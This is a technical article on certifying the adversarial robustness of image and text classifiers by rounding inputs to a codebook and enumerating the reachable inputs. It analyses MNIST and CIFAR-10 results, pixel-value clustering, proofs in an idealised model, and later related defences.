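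Hoeffding's inequality is conservative here because it ignores that rates near 0 or 1 vary less from sample to sample. An exact binomial calculation gives a lower bound of about 3.85% at ε = 0.30 and about 96.0% at ε = 0.10. The printed figure is therefore too high at ε = 0.30, the largest budget, and lower than necessary at ε = 0.10, where the method does well. The mistake does not affect the main result of the experiment.

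These bounds assume that the test images are independent draws from the distribution of interest and that nobody used them to choose F or the codebook. The confidence level applies to each row separately, so the chance that at least one of the seven bounds is wrong could be as high as 7%.

### Comparison with current certified accuracies

Using enumeration, Chen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 96.43% at ε = 0.1, which was 2.25 points higher than the 94.18% that was the best they knew of at that budget. The earlier figure came from a much more complex method by Kolter and Wong, which encloses all the outputs that a network can produce in a convex region.

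It has since lost that lead to certified training, which trains a network so that a verifier can prove its robustness afterwards. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reimplemented the main methods in one library and tuned them all equally carefully. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) added a second network as a teacher, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) searched automatically for the best settings of existing methods. None of the networks in these papers rounds its input.

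Two other results are for binarised networks, whose weights and internal signals are binary, with rounded inputs. Jia and Rinard checked such networks with a Boolean satisfiability solver. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, converted the digits to black and white and used integer programming, which searches for whole-number solutions to linear constraints.

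| Work | Input | Certified, ε = 0.1 | Certified, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (enumeration) | two codewords | 96.43% | 4.31% |
| Mao and colleagues (best method) | not rounded | 98.52% | 93.95% |
| Melis and colleagues | not rounded | 98.53% | 93.98% |
| Kaulen and colleagues (best setting) | not rounded | not tested | 94.00% |
| Jia and Rinard (larger network) | coarse steps | 91.68% | 77.59% |
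| Lazarus and Kochenderfer | black and white | 88.24% | 61.78% |

In all of these results, the attacker can change every pixel by up to ε. On 10,000 images, 0.01 percentage points is one image, so the three results for certified training are effectively equal. Kaulen and colleagues found that several methods had nearly the same results at ε = 0.3, and they think certified training has probably reached its limit on MNIST.

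At ε = 0.1, enumeration is 2.1 points behind. A higher cap would not close the gap, because 2.27% of the images have proven failures and the total would be only 97.73% even if every "unable" image turned out to be robust. Most of the difference comes from the base classifier, which gets 1.9% of the unaltered digits wrong, compared with 0.75% for the network that Melis and colleagues trained for this budget. A more accurate F might close the gap.

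At ε = 0.3 the gap is almost 90 points, and here the cap causes it. The discretised system may be the more robust of the two, since the attack left it with 97.24% accuracy, but nobody can establish that by enumeration. If half of the test images have 47 or more changeable pixels, certifying that half would take at least 22,000 years at a million evaluations a second. I would not put much trust in the 97.24% either, because attacks on systems that round can miss many adversarial inputs. For the larger binarised network at ε = 0.3, Jia and Rinard measured 87.90% accuracy under attack, but only 77.59% with their exact check. For the network of Melis and colleagues at the same ε, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are only 0.66 points apart.

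Enumeration still has one advantage in that it works on networks not trained for verification. Mao and colleagues also tried their verifier on ordinary adversarially trained networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and it certified none of the first ten MNIST images at either budget. That limit is close to the 18 minutes that 2³⁰ evaluations would take. When Chen and colleagues put a codebook in front of what was apparently also an adversarially trained network, they could certify 96.43% of the images at ε = 0.1.

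The binarised networks have lower certified accuracies, but for a different reason. Both verifiers are exact and neither ran out of time, so every image they did not certify either has an adversarial example or was already misclassified. Lazarus and Kochenderfer used black-and-white inputs, which give the same kind of family as the two codewords of Chen and colleagues, and at ε = 0.3 their slowest image took 4.54 seconds. A verifier can therefore still check a family quickly when it is far too large to enumerate, if it can use the structure of F.

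## Why clustered pixel values keep the family small

For a given codebook and budget, the image's pixel values alone decide whether its family is small enough to enumerate.

### The changeable-pixel condition

A greyscale pixel is changeable if and only if its value lies within ε of a boundary, meaning a midpoint between neighbouring codewords:

|x_i − b| ≤ ε for some boundary b,

apart from ties. Each boundary thus has a band around it of width 2ε, and m is the number of pixels whose values fall in one of these bands.

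If the bands contain a share p of the image's n pixels, then m = p·n, and with two codewords the family has 2^(p·n) members. Once the codebook and the budget fix the position of the bands, p depends only on the data. With codewords 0 and 1 and ε = 0.3, the band runs from 0.2 to 0.8. An image whose values are spread evenly over the scale has 60% of its pixels in the band, or about 470 of 784 for an image the size of an MNIST digit. A purely black-and-white image has no pixels in the band, so its family has one member.

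Each additional codeword adds another boundary and another band. If the k codewords are evenly spaced and the pixel values are evenly spread, the bands contain a fraction 2ε(k − 1) of the pixels, until they cover the whole scale. At ε = 0.1, that is 20% for two codewords, 60% for four and 100% for six.

### Pixel values in MNIST

Chen and colleagues plotted a histogram of the pixel values in MNIST. Most pixels are black or nearly white, and so few lie in between that the plot needs a logarithmic scale to show them. This pattern comes from how the dataset was made. According to *The MNIST Database*, the dataset's web page, the original scans were purely black and white. The makers shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 × 20 pixels, then placed it in a field of 28 × 28 pixels. The shrinking introduced grey levels because it used anti-aliasing, which gives a pixel an intermediate value if the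 edge of a stroke runs through it. Grey pixels should therefore occur mainly along the edges of strokes.

To measure how many pixels can change, Chen and colleagues computed

(1/n) · log_k |E(x)|

for each image, where k is the number of codewords and |E(x)| is the size of the exact family. With two codewords, |E(x)| = 2ᵐ, so this measure is m/n, the share of changeable pixels. They report a median of about 0.06, and 0.06 × 784 is about 47.

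The paper gives the median size of the family as 47, but by its own formula 47 is the exponent and the size is 2⁴⁷. The next sentence correctly gives 47 as the number of pixels, out of 784, that can change, and for colour photographs the paper treats the corresponding number as an exponent. The mistake is only in the wording, but a reader who took it literally would think that enumeration needs 47 runs of F instead of about 140 trillion.

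They do not state the budget behind the figure of 0.06. Their certificate table rules out budgets up to 0.15, and fitting a curve to it can narrow the choice further. Suppose that the number of changeable pixels per image follows a bell curve whose centre and width both grow in proportion to ε. Fitted to the rows for ε = 0.15 and ε = 0.20, this curve predicts that 90% of the images exceed the cap at ε = 0.25 and 95% at ε = 0.30, close to the measured 89.5% and 95.7%. The fitted medians at those two budgets are 38 and 45 changeable pixels. A rounded value of 0.06 can stand for 44 to 50 pixels, so the median very probably belongs to ε = 0.30, which Chen and colleagues also used for their attacks on MNIST. The fit is rough, and it fails at ε = 0.10 and below, where it predicts almost no images over the cap but the table has up to 1.3%, evidently because a few digits contain far more grey than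 the rest.

At ε = 0.30, the typical digit has 47 changeable pixels, a tenth of the 470 it would have if pixel values were evenly spread. Its family therefore has 2⁴⁷ members rather than 2⁴⁷⁰.

### An idealised model

Chen and colleagues also analysed a simplified model of images in which clustering provably defeats the attacker. Every pixel is a colour with three whole-number channels, each from 1 to K. There are k true codewords, and any two of them are at least Γ apart. To generate an image, the model first draws a "skeleton" u, in which every pixel is exactly one of the true codewords, and then adds noise to each pixel. The noise has size at most Γ/8, and the probability that it has size t is

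α·exp(−t²/σ²),

where σ sets how quickly large noise becomes rare. Setting t = 0 shows that α is the probability of no noise at all. Averaged over positions in the image, each codeword is equally common, a condition that Chen and colleagues say can be relaxed. The label can depend on the image in any way.

The defender does not know the true codewords and has to learn approximations from training images. Suppose each learned codeword is within ν of the true one. How large a budget does an attacker need to change a pixel's codeword?

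Let a pixel's true codeword be c*, with learned version c, and let c′ be the learned version of any other codeword. Noise moves the pixel by at most Γ/8 from c*, and the attacker moves it by at most ε more, to a value v. By the triangle inequality,

‖v − c‖ ≤ Γ/8 + ε + ν,

‖v − c′‖ ≥ Γ − Γ/8 − ε − ν.

T still chooses c if the upper bound in the first line is smaller than the lower bound in the second, which simplifies to

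ε < 3Γ/8 − ν.

More generally, if the noise has size at most β, the condition is ε < Γ/2 − β − ν, so the safe budget is half the distance between codewords, minus the noise and the error in the codebook. This assumes that noise, attack and rounding are all measured in the same norm. If T rounds colours using a different distance from the one that limits the attacker, the budget must include the conversion factors that apply to colour codewords in general.

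Chen and colleagues assume Γ > 16ν and conclude that budgets up to 5ν are safe. This agrees with the derivation, because 3Γ/8 − ν equals 5ν when Γ = 16ν. They call this a fivefold boost in robustness, but the factor of five comes from the weakest case they allow. If Γ = 80ν, for example, the safe budget is 29ν.

Below this limit, every pixel has exactly one reachable codeword, so m = 0 and the family has one member. Certifying an image then takes a single run of F.

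MNIST does not fit the model exactly. With true codewords 0 and 1, the noise limit is 0.125, so under the model no pixel should have a value between 0.125 and 0.875. But if the median of 47 is for ε = 0.30, half of the images have at least about 47 pixels between 0.2 and 0.8. The derivation still applies to every pixel within the noise limit, so at this budget only pixels outside the limit can be changeable, and m is at most the number of those pixels.

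### Finding the codewords

The model's guarantee requires a learned codebook that is close to the true one. Chen and colleagues build the learned codebook with a greedy algorithm that takes the training images, the number of codewords k and a distance r as inputs.

1. Pool all the pixels of the training images and count how often each value occurs.
2. Make the most frequent value a codeword.
3. Remove from the pool every pixel within r of that codeword.
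4. Repeat until there are k codewords.

The general version estimates density with a kernel, which also gives weight to pixels with nearby values, but Chen and colleagues used plain counts. On MNIST they set k = 2 and r = 0.6. The boundary is then more than 0.3 from either codeword, so an attacker with ε = 0.3 cannot push a pixel across it if the pixel starts exactly at a codeword.

The first version of the paper reported that standard clustering methods such as k-means and k-medoids, which choose centres close to the data on average, did not work well. The 2019 version retracted this for k-medoids. The clusters in MNIST are so distinct that the method of finding them hardly matters. With two codewords and an adversarially trained network, accuracy under attack was 97.20% with k-medoids and had been 97.24% with the greedy algorithm. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing,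 k-medoids found better codewords than the greedy algorithm.

#### Why the algorithm succeeds in the model

Lemma 1 of the paper states that, in the model, the algorithm with r = 2ν finds exactly one codeword within ν of each true codeword, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof compares frequencies. A pixel has exactly the value of a given true codeword with probability at least α/k, because the skeleton has that codeword with probability 1/k and the noise is zero with probability α. A value at distance ν or more from every true codeword has probability at most α·exp(−ν²/σ²). With N training pixels, Hoeffding's inequality puts every observed frequency within

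γ = √( (4/N)·ln(K/δ) )

of its true probability. Chen and colleagues then set

ν = σ·√( ln( 1 / (1/k − 2γ/α) ) ),

which is just large enough for the true codewords to outnumber every value further than ν from all of them. The most frequent value in the pool is therefore always within ν of some true codeword. Removing everything within 2ν of it takes out the whole neighbourhood of radius ν around that true codeword, so the algorithm cannot choose from there again. The other true codewords are too far away to be affected.

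The experiment used an r much larger than 2ν, which must be below Γ/8. But the same argument works for any r between 2ν and Γ − ν, a range that includes 0.6 when the true codewords are 0 and 1.

The proof has a gap because Hoeffding's inequality requires independent observations, but the model allows any dependence between the pixels of an image. In the extreme case where every pixel of an image has the same codeword, 784 pixels would be hardly more informative than one. Taking N to be the number of images repairs the proof, since the images are independent. For 50,000 images of 784 pixels, with K = 256 and δ = 0.01, this change raises γ from 0.001 to 0.028. If half the pixels have no noise and there are two codewords, ν rises only from 0.84σ to 0.98σ.

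More data cannot make ν arbitrarily small, because ν approaches σ·√(ln k) as N grows and γ goes to zero. In that limit, the assumption Γ > 16ν requires a separation of more than 13σ for two codewords and more than 38σ for 300. A larger codebook therefore needs tighter clusters, and it also has to fit more codewords into the same range of values.

### What the guarantee asks of the base classifier

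Proposition 1 combines the codebook with the safe budget. For ε ≤ 5ν, and with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, the robust accuracy of the system is at least

min over G of Pr[ F(G(u)) = y ],

where u is the skeleton of the image and G replaces each true codeword by some value within ν of it.

The proposition requires less of F than Chen and colleagues' reading suggests. They read it as reducing a large attack to a small one, so that the system withstands changes of size 5ν if F withstands changes of size ν. But G replaces each codeword with the same value in every image, and that value is determined by the learned codebook, which the attacker can't influence. The minimum over G is needed only because the proposition has to hold before the codebook is known. Once it is known, T(z) is the same image for every permitted z, so robust accuracy equals the ordinary accuracy of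 the discretised system. F therefore doesn't have to be robust and only has to classify cleanly rounded images correctly, which can be measured on a test set.

Real MNIST digits fall short of this ideal. Chen and colleagues rounded each pixel to one of the two codewords before passing the images to a network trained without attacked images. It classified 98.81% of the rounded test images correctly, and in the model an attack would not lower that figure. With ε = 0.3, its accuracy under attack was 75.3%. The adversarially trained network lost less than one point. If the model were accurate, neither network would lose anything under attack, although Chen and colleagues see the better result with adversarial training as consistent with their proposition. The first network's loss of more than 23 points must come from changeable pixels, which the attacker can turn from black to white. A network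 has to be robust itself to cope with several of those at once.

Clustering still does most of the work for the ordinary network, whose accuracy under the same budget was 0.00% without rounding.

### Larger images

A 28 × 28 pixel digit is very small, and larger images have more changeable pixels. How fast their number grows depends on where those pixels are. The estimates below are extrapolations from the MNIST median, not measurements on larger digits.

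If a fixed share of the pixels is changeable, doubling the image's side length to 56 pixels quadruples the number of changeable pixels, from 47 to 188. If the changeable pixels lie only along the edges of strokes, in a line about as thin as before, their number grows with the length of the edges and doubles to 94.

| Side length | Changeable, fixed share | Family | Changeable, edges only | Family |
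|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 47 | 2⁴⁷ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 47 | 2⁴⁷ ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 56 | 188 | 2¹⁸⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁵⁶ | 94 | 2⁹⁴ ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁸ |
| 112 | 752 | 2⁷⁵² ≈ 2.4 × 10²²⁶ | 188 | 2¹⁸⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁵⁶ |

How MNIST was made supports the edges-only estimate, provided the larger digits are made from the original black-and-white scans. Anti-aliasing would again produce a thin grey line, now running through twice as many pixels. If the existing 28 × 28 images were enlarged instead, copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block would exactly quadruple the number of changeable pixels, and smooth interpolation would make the grey line wider as well as longer.

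Even under the edges-only estimate, the number of changeable pixels, m, grows like √n, so the size of the family still grows faster than any fixed power of n. The growth would be polynomial only if m grew no faster than the logarithm of n. Clustering makes enumeration feasible for small images, but the method still does not run in polynomial time.

### Changing the pixel values and keeping the task

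If clustering matters as much as this account suggests, changing only the distribution of pixel values should change robustness, even if the pictures still show the same things. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) tested this on networks that do not round their input.

They begin with a mathematical example in which the images are spread evenly over all possible pixel values and the label depends only on whether the first pixel is above 0.5. An attacker can change a perfect classifier's answer on a fraction 2ε of the images. They then rearrange the images with a reversible map so that the label depends on whether the average of all n pixels is above 0.5. This loses no information about the labels, so a perfect classifier still exists, but the attacker now succeeds on a fraction of at least 1 − 1/(4nε²). For 784 pixels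 and ε = 0.1, the attacker's success rate rises from 20% to at least 96.8%.

Ding and colleagues made altered copies of two datasets and trained new networks on each copy. They blurred MNIST digits with an averaging filter and kept the brighter of the old and new values at each pixel, which puts grey around the strokes. They also rounded the digits to black and white. They increased the saturation of the colour photographs in CIFAR-10, which here means pushing every channel value towards 0 or 1. A saturation level of 2 leaves a photograph unchanged, and an infinite level rounds every channel to 0 or 1. The last column below gives upper bounds on robust accuracy.

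| Images | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| **MNIST, ε = 0.3** | | |
| Black and white | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| Blurred, filter width 4 | 99.1% | 90.3% |
| Blurred, filter width 8 | 99.0% | 83.1% |
| **CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255** | | |
| Original | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| Saturation level 4 | 93.8% | 64.0% |
| Saturation level 16 | 92.9% | 79.4% |
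| Infinite saturation | 80.3% | 79.7% |

Ordinary accuracy barely changed until the saturation became extreme, but accuracy under attack changed by 15 points on MNIST and by more than 36 on CIFAR-10. At infinite saturation, the attack changed the network's answer on only 0.8% of the photographs. Nearly all the remaining errors were on photographs that the network misclassified without an attack.

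An experiment on Fashion-MNIST shows that a task can become easier to defend even as it becomes harder to learn. When Ding and colleagues replaced the pictures of clothing with black-and-white outlines, ordinary accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, but accuracy under attack with adversarial training rose from 65.3% to 86.6%.

They also used a verifier to bound the share of test images that were misclassified or open to attack. On black-and-white MNIST with ε = 0.3, the bound was 3.00%, compared with 37.70% on the original digits. Most of that difference was probably due to the training method, since the best of the later methods that Mao and colleagues compared has an error of only about 6% on the original digits.

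In all these experiments, the attacker starts from the altered image and the network receives the attacked values without rounding, so the experiments do not measure the size of any family. If the inputs were first discretised to the codewords 0 and 1, an attack with ε = 0.3 could not change any pixel of a black-and-white digit, and accuracy under attack would equal accuracy on unaltered images. Without rounding, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.9% on unaltered digits to 98.1% under attack.

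Ding and colleagues tested two simple explanations for the differences in robustness, and neither was enough. The first was that pixel values near 0 or 1 leave the attacker less room before reaching the end of the scale. When the researchers let the attack go beyond the scale, accuracy under attack fell by 2 points on black-and-white MNIST and hardly changed on the other versions, so lack of room could not explain the differences. The second was the distance between images of different classes. They shrank the range of values in the original and black-and-white digits until this distance matched that of digits blurred with a filter of width 5, but accuracy under attack still ranged from about 90% on the blurred digits to 95% on the originals and 98.5% on the black-and-white ones.

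Ranking these three versions by their number of pixels near the midpoint would give the right order. The shrunken black-and-white digits have the values 0.105 and 0.895, both 0.395 from the midpoint, so a budget of 0.3 cannot move any of their pixels across it. The originals have some grey pixels within 0.3 of the midpoint, and blurring adds more. Ding and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a network that does not round its input has no fixed boundary at 0.5, though it may learn to treat grey values much as a rounding step would.

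### Grouping words instead of pixel values

The same approach has worked better for text, where designers can choose the clusters with the attack in mind. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) defends text classifiers against misspellings. The attacker can make one typo in each word by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or swapping two neighbouring letters, but cannot change the first or last letter. Typos in different words are independent, so the set of possible sentences is a product, like the set of images under an ℓ∞ budget. "The movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions, and film reviews in the standard SST-2 collection have 10⁹⁷ on average.

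Jones and colleagues sorted the 100,000 most frequent English words into clusters and replaced each word with the most frequent member of its cluster. A misspelling outside this vocabulary went to the cluster of the most frequent word it could have come from, and any other unknown string became a special token. The classifier, a version of the language model BERT, received only the result. In the terms used for images, the clusters are the codebook, and a word is changeable if some typo moves it to another cluster.

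One way to form clusters is to put any two words that share a possible typo into the same cluster. For example, "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut". No typo can then move a vocabulary word to another cluster, but chains of shared typos also merge words such as "at" and "about" that have no typo in common. Another method starts with each word in its own cluster and merges clusters step by step, balancing the number of clusters that typos can reach against the loss of distinctions between words. Both factors are weighted by word frequency, so the method keeps "at" and "about" apart but lets typos move the rare word "abet" to another cluster.

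| Average over six tasks | Shared-typo clusters | Step-by-step clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with only one reachable encoding | 61.9% | 45.9% |
| Accuracy without typos | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Accuracy under a heuristic attack | 70.6% | 73.4% |
| Robust accuracy, by enumeration | 70.0% | 71.3% |

With the step-by-step clusters, most sentences in SST-2 have fewer than nine reachable encodings, as do most in RTE, the task with the smallest share of sentences that have a single encoding. Jones and colleagues could therefore run the classifier on every member of almost every family. They set a cap of 10,000 encodings and counted the 0.009% of test examples that exceeded it as failures, so the robust accuracies are exact to within a hundredth of a percentage point. On MNIST at ε = 0.30, by contrast, a much higher cap excluded nearly all the images.

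Exact checking also found errors that the heuristic attack had missed, which lowered measured accuracy by about 2 points for the step-by-step clusters. The defence reduces accuracy on correctly spelled text, where ordinary BERT reaches 86.2%. But BERT with a typo corrector in front of it fell from 78.2% accuracy without typos to 35.3% under the heuristic attack alone.

Jones and colleagues matched the idealised model exactly for a different attack, in which the attacker can reorder the inner letters of each word, so that "perturbation" may become "peabreuottin". The attack never changes the first letter, the last letter or the sorted inner letters, so an encoding based on them gives every sentence a family of one. Accuracy without an attack and robust accuracy were therefore equal, at 81.4%.

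Pixel values do not allow such a clean solution. Two greys share a possible attacked value whenever they are at most 2ε apart. If the data contain greys all along the scale with no gap wider than 2ε, as MNIST does, clustering by shared values joins black to white through the greys between them and leaves a single codeword. A useful pixel codebook must therefore draw a boundary through values that occur in the data, and the family stays small only if those values are rare.

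## What happens when pixel values do not cluster

A codebook must meet two requirements, which Chen and colleagues call separability and representativity. The codewords must lie far enough apart that an attacker cannot move many pixels from one to another, and the rounded images must keep enough detail for some classifier to label them accurately. If pixel values cluster around a few points, one codebook can meet both requirements. Binary inputs are the extreme case, because rounding them removes every change smaller than 0.5, as *Quantum Parity Representations* (2026) points out.

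If pixel values spread over the whole scale, the requirements conflict, because only a few codewords fit if they must be far apart. Suppose any two colour codewords must differ by more than 64 of the 255 steps in at least one channel. Dividing each channel into four blocks of 64 values gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 boxes, and no box can hold two codewords, so the codebook has at most 64 colours. By the same argument, a minimum distance of 48 steps allows at most 216 colours, and a minimum of 16 steps allows at most 4,096. Chen and colleagues lowered the distance from 64 to 48 to 16 as they went from 10 codewords to 50 to 100. Even with codewords 16 steps apart, an attacker with a budget of 8 steps can still switch many of the pixels that lie between them to a different codeword.

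Evenly spaced greys have the same problem. *QCLR* (2026), a defence for systems that recognise human actions from skeleton data, rounds each input value to a multiple of 0.1. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 can then change every rounded value.

### An example with one pixel

Chen and colleagues illustrate the conflict with images of a single pixel. They divide the scale from 0 to 1 into many short, equal intervals and alternate the correct class from one interval to the next. If there are far fewer codewords than intervals, each codeword stands for images of both classes, so accuracy is poor. If there are about as many codewords as intervals, the codewords lie so close together that a tiny change to the pixel moves it to a different codeword.

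We can put numbers on the loss of accuracy. With J intervals and evenly spread images, k codewords allow an accuracy of at most

1/2 + k/(2J).

The values that round to one codeword form a single stretch of the scale. The two classes alternate along it, so one class can outnumber the other by at most one interval's worth of images, or 1/J of the total when there are J intervals. Choosing the better label for that codeword therefore raises accuracy by at most 1/(2J) over guessing. With 100 intervals, two codewords allow at most 51% accuracy, ten allow at most 55%, and perfect accuracy requires 100.

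But robustness would fail in this example even without rounding, because no classifier can have robust accuracy above 50%. Each image in an odd-numbered interval forms a pair with the image 0.01 brighter, which belongs to the other class. An attacker with ε = 0.005 can move both images to the value halfway between them. A classifier gives that value only one label, so it fails on at least one image in each pair.

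Photographs differ from this example because changing every channel by 8 steps does not turn a picture of a frog into one of a truck. A classifier that is both accurate and robust may well exist for photographs, so the case against codebooks must rely on measurements of real images and networks.

### The pixel values of CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 training images contain about 4 million distinct colours, roughly a quarter of those a file can store. To look for clusters, Chen and colleagues counted how many training pixels lie within 8 steps of a given colour in every channel. The largest count was 1,567,080, or about 3% of the pixels, while many colours had only hundreds or a few thousand neighbours. The dense region runs along the line of greys, where red, green and blue are equal, and Chen and colleagues saw no clear separation into clusters.

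Their greedy algorithm, which repeatedly picks the most frequent remaining colour, therefore places codewords along the grey line. These codewords represent strong colours badly and do not separate the pixels around them.

With 300 codewords, the median value of their measure of family size was about 0.27, which corresponds to a family of

300²⁷⁶ ≈ 5 × 10⁶⁸³

discretised images. In powers of two this is about 2²²⁷¹, compared with 2⁴⁷ for the median MNIST digit. The exponent 276 does not mean that 276 pixels can take any of the 300 codewords while the rest stay fixed. A family of this size would also arise if each of the 1,024 pixels had between four and five reachable codewords, which is a more realistic picture of an attacker who can move colours only slightly.

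Very coarse rounding can make enumeration feasible even for photographs, but only if the budget is tiny. If each channel has two levels and its stored values are spread evenly over the scale, a budget of one step allows only the values 127 and 128 to switch. About 24 of the 3,072 values in an image would then be able to switch, so the family has 2²⁴ members, or about 17 million. A budget of two steps already gives 2⁴⁸ members. Rounding to two levels per channel also lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 80.4%, even after Chen and colleagues retrained the network on the rounded images.

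### Accuracy with few and many codewords

Chen and colleagues put codebooks fitted to CIFAR-10 in front of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. They tested each network as it was, then again after retraining it on discretised images. Each cell below shows accuracy on unaltered images, followed by accuracy under attack. They attacked the ordinary network with ε = 2/255 and the adversarially trained one with ε = 8/255, so accuracy under attack cannot be compared between the two networks.

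| Codewords | Ordinary, as it was | Ordinary, retrained | Adversarial, as it was | Adversarial, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.2% / 15.9% | 68.5% / 46.7% | 63.2% / 24.4% | 68.3% / 33.2% |
| 10 | 42.7% / 16.4% | 81.6% / 43.4% | 78.3% / 34.7% | 81.0% / 43.8% |
| 300 | 91.3% / 7.6% | 94.4% / 20.5% | 87.3% / 46.9% | 86.8% / 46.6% |
| No rounding | 95.0% / 4.2% | – | 87.3% / 45.5% | – |

The conflict is clearest in the retrained ordinary network, where going from 2 codewords to 300 raises accuracy by 26 points and lowers accuracy under attack by the same amount. More codewords improve both figures for the adversarially trained network. Its best accuracy under attack is only 1.4 points higher than without rounding, so nearly all of its resistance comes from the training.

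None of the figures under attack is a certificate, and with families as large as 300²⁷⁶ nobody could obtain one by enumeration.

Colour and image size do not fully explain the loss of accuracy. Fashion-MNIST pictures are greyscale and the same size as MNIST digits, but they contain many more intermediate greys. Rounding to two codewords lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by only 0.4 points on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell by 14 points with the greedy codebook and almost 9 with k-medoids. The perturbation budget for Fashion-MNIST is ε = 0.1, a third of the one used for MNIST.

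| Fashion-MNIST, two codewords | Ordinary, as it was | Ordinary, retrained | Adversarial, as it was | Adversarial, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy codebook | 77.2% / 38.1% | 86.7% / 41.8% | 82.7% / 66.5% | 86.2% / 70.1% |
| k-medoids codebook | 82.5% / 48.4% | 87.9% / 51.5% | 84.8% / 73.6% | 87.6% / 74.3% |
| No rounding | 91.2% / 0.0% | – | 86.3% / 71.5% | – |

The figures for the retrained ordinary networks are probably much too high. Ryan Feng, Wu-chi Feng and Atul Prakash repeated the experiment with their own networks in *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness*. Their retrained network kept 47.6% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 79.8% on MNIST under the attack Chen and colleagues designed. They then tried Square Attack, which searches at random and needs no gradients, on 500 images from each dataset. Accuracy fell to 7.2% on Fashion-MNIST and 1.6% on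 MNIST. The Fashion-MNIST accuracy of the adversarially trained network with a fixed codebook hardly changed.

The conflict also appears in much newer networks. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) protected DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, without retraining it. They used Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which rounds pixels one at a time and passes each rounding error to neighbours not yet rounded. The table shows results for classifying photographs with ε = 3/255, under the strongest of three attacks not designed to account for the dithering.

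| Levels per channel | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.5% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 91.7% | 75.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 94.8% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 94.9% | 0.7% |
| No dithering | 94.9% | 0.4% |

Three levels look like a good compromise. Belousov and colleagues also report that the defence withstood an attacker who anticipates the dithering, though that again gives only an upper bound. A certificate would be harder to compute for dithering than for ordinary rounding, because changing one pixel can alter how later pixels round. The exact family is then no longer a product, even though the codebook is fixed.

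### From a large family to an adversarial member

Chen and colleagues use the size of these families to argue that discretisation is unlikely to protect an ordinary network on photographs. They assume that tiny regions with different labels fill the whole ball of permitted images around x. They add that a codebook that preserves accuracy must divide this ball into very many equivalence classes, each containing the images that round to the same result. They conclude that some region with a wrong label is "very likely" to lie in a different class from x, where the attacker can reach it.

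The premise about the number of classes is well supported as long as one codebook is used for the whole dataset. In the experiments, the ordinary network came close to its original accuracy only with 100 or more codewords, and the median family with 300 codewords is enormous.

But a large family need not contain an adversarial member. A classifier that calls every picture a truck gives all 300²⁷⁶ members the same label, so it is robust on every picture of a truck. Robustness depends on F even when the size of the family is fixed, as experiments by Feng and colleagues show. With 300 codewords and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had 0.00% accuracy under attack, or 0.09% after retraining. An adversarially trained network had 52.9% with families of the same size.

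The argument therefore depends on the premise about the labels, which needs restating. Chen and colleagues describe the labels that F gives to images in the ball, but the system computes F(T(z)), so F receives only rounded images. A region with a wrong label is harmless if no rounded image falls in it. Rounded images can also lie well outside the ball, because a coarse codebook may move a pixel by much more than ε. The argument requires F to give different labels to members of the exact family. Successful attacks prove that ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 do this for almost every image, but attacks on adversarially trained networks have found such variation for only about half of the images.

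Chen and colleagues also use equivalence classes to explain a gap between training and test images. With 50 codewords, adversarial retraining brought accuracy under attack to nearly 100% on the training images, but to no more than 50% on the test images. They suggest that retraining corrects labels only in the equivalence classes of the training images, and that test images fall in different ones. This is plausible, but networks without a codebook have a similar gap, so we can learn little about discretisation from it.

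Experiments with learned codebooks can also separate the effect of the codebook from that of the network. An image tokenizer is a neural network that turns a picture into a sequence of vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, tested a classifier built on the tokenizer UniTok, using photographs from ten ImageNet classes. An attack with ε = 2/255 reduced its accuracy from 99.2% to 0.0%. They then left the codebook unchanged and trained only the encoder, the part before the codebook, to produce nearly the same vectors for attacked and unaltered images. Accuracy under the same attack rose to 92.1% and stayed at 99.2% on unaltered images.

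In *Cracks in Embeddings*, Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026) also found, for chest X-rays, that a learned codebook trained only on clean images gave no protection by itself. However, their design is a weak test of discretisation because it adds the unrounded features back to the rounded ones, so small changes can bypass the codebook.

### A codebook for each image

Feng and colleagues challenge the premise that accuracy requires many codewords close together. A dataset may contain colours from the whole scale even if each image contains only a few that are far apart. A stop sign is mostly red and white, and a flamingo in water is mostly pink and blue. A codebook shared by both pictures needs red and pink, which are close together, but if each picture has its own codebook, neither codebook needs both colours.

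They use an artificial dataset to prove that splitting each image's pixels according to its own values can help. They round MNIST digits to black and white, then recolour each digit with every pair of greys at least w steps apart on the 0 to 255 scale. Their rule splits each image's pixels at the midpoint between its darkest and lightest values, which keeps the two groups intact if ε < w/4. Making the darker group black and the lighter group white then recovers the original black-and-white digit exactly, so robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy on the black-and-white digits.

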